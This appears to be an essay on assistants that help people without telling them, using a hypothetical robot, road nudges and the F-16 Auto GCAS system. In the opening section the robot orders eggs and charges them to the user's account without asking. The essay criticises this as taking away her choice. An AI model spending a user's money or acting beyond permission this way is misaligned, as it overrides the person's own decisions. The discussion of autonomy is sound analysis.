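A common defence of silent help is that it leaves people's goals alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie about how to reach a goal makes the person less likely to reach it but leaves intact their capacity to reflect on what they want. Silent help with the means instead makes the person more likely to succeed, so it is hard to see what they have lost.

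But people choose their goals partly by what they expect those goals to cost. Suppose Alice decides to bake a cake because she wrongly thinks there are eggs in the refrigerator. The assistant, Pepper, orders some by courier, charges them to her account and puts them in the refrigerator before she looks. Alice bakes her cake and is pleased with it. If she had known there were no eggs, she might have made a fruit salad and kept the money. Her false belief was about the means, but it was also one of her reasons for choosing to bake a cake.

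Pepper made her belief come true, which served her existing goal but took away her chance to revise it. Her behaviour would not reveal this, because she would bake just as she would have if the eggs had been there. A robot that judges its help by whether people finish their tasks would count this as a success.

Silent help can also strengthen the habit behind a mistake. The encyclopedia raises this worry about "nudges", which steer people towards better choices by changing how the options appear. Many people keep the default option, so an employer may enrol its staff in a pension unless they opt out. Staff who do nothing then get a pension, which rewards them for not thinking about it. Silent help would likewise give Alice less reason to check for eggs before starting her next cake.

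Some nudges work by giving people a false impression. On some sharp bends, road authorities paint the lane lines closer together so drivers feel they are going faster than they are and slow down. The exaggerated tilt indicator in the lander game is similar, though it was meant to give the player a true belief about the craft. In both cases, people can't weigh the reason for the help because they don't know anyone is helping them.

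To separate harmless cases from troubling ones, the encyclopedia suggests that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if, once they learned about it, they would reject it and it would stop working. Alice would hardly object to learning that Pepper had put her bowl back, but she might well object to the courier's bill.

### Telling the person afterwards

Perhaps Pepper could meet this objection by acting first and telling Alice afterwards. Saying "There were no eggs, so I had some delivered" takes a few seconds and corrects her false belief. She learns what happened, what it cost and how Pepper behaves when she isn't looking.

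In the case of the eggs, an explanation afterwards comes too late. The money is gone, so Alice can refuse the next delivery but not this one. Pepper also didn't need to act first. It had time to order the eggs, so it had time to ask her, and Mill's condition was not met. Explaining afterwards gives someone back their choice only if they can still reverse what the helper did. With the bowl, it doesn't matter when Pepper explains, because Alice can always put it back where she likes.

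Telling people afterwards has a clear advantage over telling them beforehand, because the helper may then have evidence to show them. Someone who doubts Pepper's word about the bowl is less likely to doubt it when Pepper is holding the bowl. In the model, suppose a person would accept only 16% of true corrections beforehand but 90% after seeing the help work once, with the other numbers as in the second setting.

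| Approach over 20 occasions | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct at the start | 28.4 |
| Act every time and say nothing | 160 |
| Act once, then correct | 168.5 |

Acting once is worth 8, and the 19 remaining occasions are worth 8.5 each, minus 1 for the correction. The 90% is an untested assumption, because Pepper never showed its 50 participants where the ball was.

Reporting also helps the robot, because if it compensates for someone's apparent error without telling them, it may never learn that it was wrong about them. If it tells Alice what it did and why, she can reply that she knew about the eggs and was going to the shop.

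Reporting every intervention would be tiresome, though, and the rule in *MindHelper* wouldn't help Pepper decide what to report, because it considers only whether a false belief blocks the current task. Pepper had made sure the missing eggs didn't stop the cake from being made, but Alice still needed to know about them because the information might have changed what she wanted to do.

With the Lunar Lander assistant's help, the craft switched between actions 84 times a minute, so the assistant couldn't report its interventions one by one. It would have to explain them together, before or after the game. Telling people in advance may not weaken this kind of help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew it had been made the default because defaults are usually effective.

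But telling people in advance isn't always enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an early advocate of nudging, has proposed that officials should not hide their actions from the public. The encyclopedia points out that a government could satisfy such a rule by announcing that it will put subliminal health messages on television. Viewers would know about the policy but still couldn't notice or resist any particular message. Lander players who knew about the assistant would be better off than those viewers if they could also switch it off.

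### A fighter jet that takes over at the last moment

Since 2014, the United States Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to stop F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The software acts only when it is too late to warn the pilot. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system takes over at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear, and then returns control to the pilot.

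The Air Force had first tried to correct pilots with numerous ground warning systems, but *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rate of these crashes had not changed. Pilots switched the warnings off because so many were false alarms. Unconscious pilots could not respond to a warning, and those who heard one might misunderstand it or make the wrong manoeuvre.

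The engineers then measured how early a rescue could begin without annoying pilots. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded that a rescue should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull would still clear the ground.

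An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a warning that leaves enough time to react comes at least half a second too early to avoid being a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no one can design a nuisance-free warning system for this purpose, so the aircraft has to recover by itself.

Waiting this long also makes the diagnosis more reliable. A pilot diving towards a hillside may still be about to pull up five seconds before the last possible moment, but by that moment a pilot who meant to pull up would almost certainly have done so. The system doesn't have to infer what the pilot believes. It only has to assume that the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground, which is a safe assumption about nearly every pilot, just as it is safe to assume that Mill's man on the bridge doesn't want to fall into the river.

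The collision avoidance system rescues pilots in the same way whether or not they hold a false belief. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* lists loss of consciousness, spatial disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload among the causes of the crashes the system is meant to prevent. A disoriented pilot may be sure that the aircraft is level when it is diving, which is a false belief about the state of the world. A pilot fixated on a target fits Mill's exception for people too absorbed to think properly, and an unconscious pilot has no beliefs about the aircraft.

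The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the figures at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. According to the laboratory, flying into the ground accounts for 75% of deaths in F-16s, and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Two sources from the laboratory differ on the share of aircraft losses these crashes cause. Its article on the congressional report says roughly half, while Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, says 26%.

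These totals are good evidence that acting at the last moment saves lives. But they don't separate rescued pilots who were disoriented from those who were unconscious, so they don't measure how well it works for people with false beliefs.

More air forces are adopting the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet. Israel's F-16s will soon have it too, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

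### What the pilots know about it

Auto GCAS takes control without asking, but pilots know that their aircraft has it, and they can switch it off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes two arrowheads on the pilot's display that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system would take over. A pilot who is watching them can pull up first, but the system doesn't rely on the pilot to respond.

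The designers also ranked preventing collisions last among their aims. Their first was to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, which includes letting the pilot intervene, according to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025).

The designers' second aim was to keep the system out of the pilot's way, because pilots will switch it off if it interferes with missions, and then it can't save anyone.

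Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers who had worked on the system to name the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with. Of these, 80% chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. In a companion study, 65% of test pilots chose the same level.

Telling the person what happened can take some work. In May 2016, a trainee passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The trainee told Thuloweit about waking up, seeing the ground and immediately starting to pull up, but the system had already begun the recovery. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the instructor, watching from another jet, couldn't tell at first whether the trainee or the system had recovered the aircraft. They worked it out after the flight from a recording of the cockpit display. Without it, the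 trainee might have come away with a new false belief, that waking up in time had been enough.

Knowing about the system also creates a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively and could use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The system was meant for pilots who fly the same way they did before they had it.

Civil aircraft may need a different balance between warning and acting. In a report for the US aviation regulator, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a version for small private aircraft that alerts the pilot, takes over, announces what it is doing and lets the pilot override it. Certified autopilots generally pull at less than twice the force of gravity, and a gentler pull has to start earlier, when the pilot may still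 be about to turn away. Early test flights suggest that having several escape routes can partly make up for this, because an aircraft that can turn aside as well as climb can wait longer.
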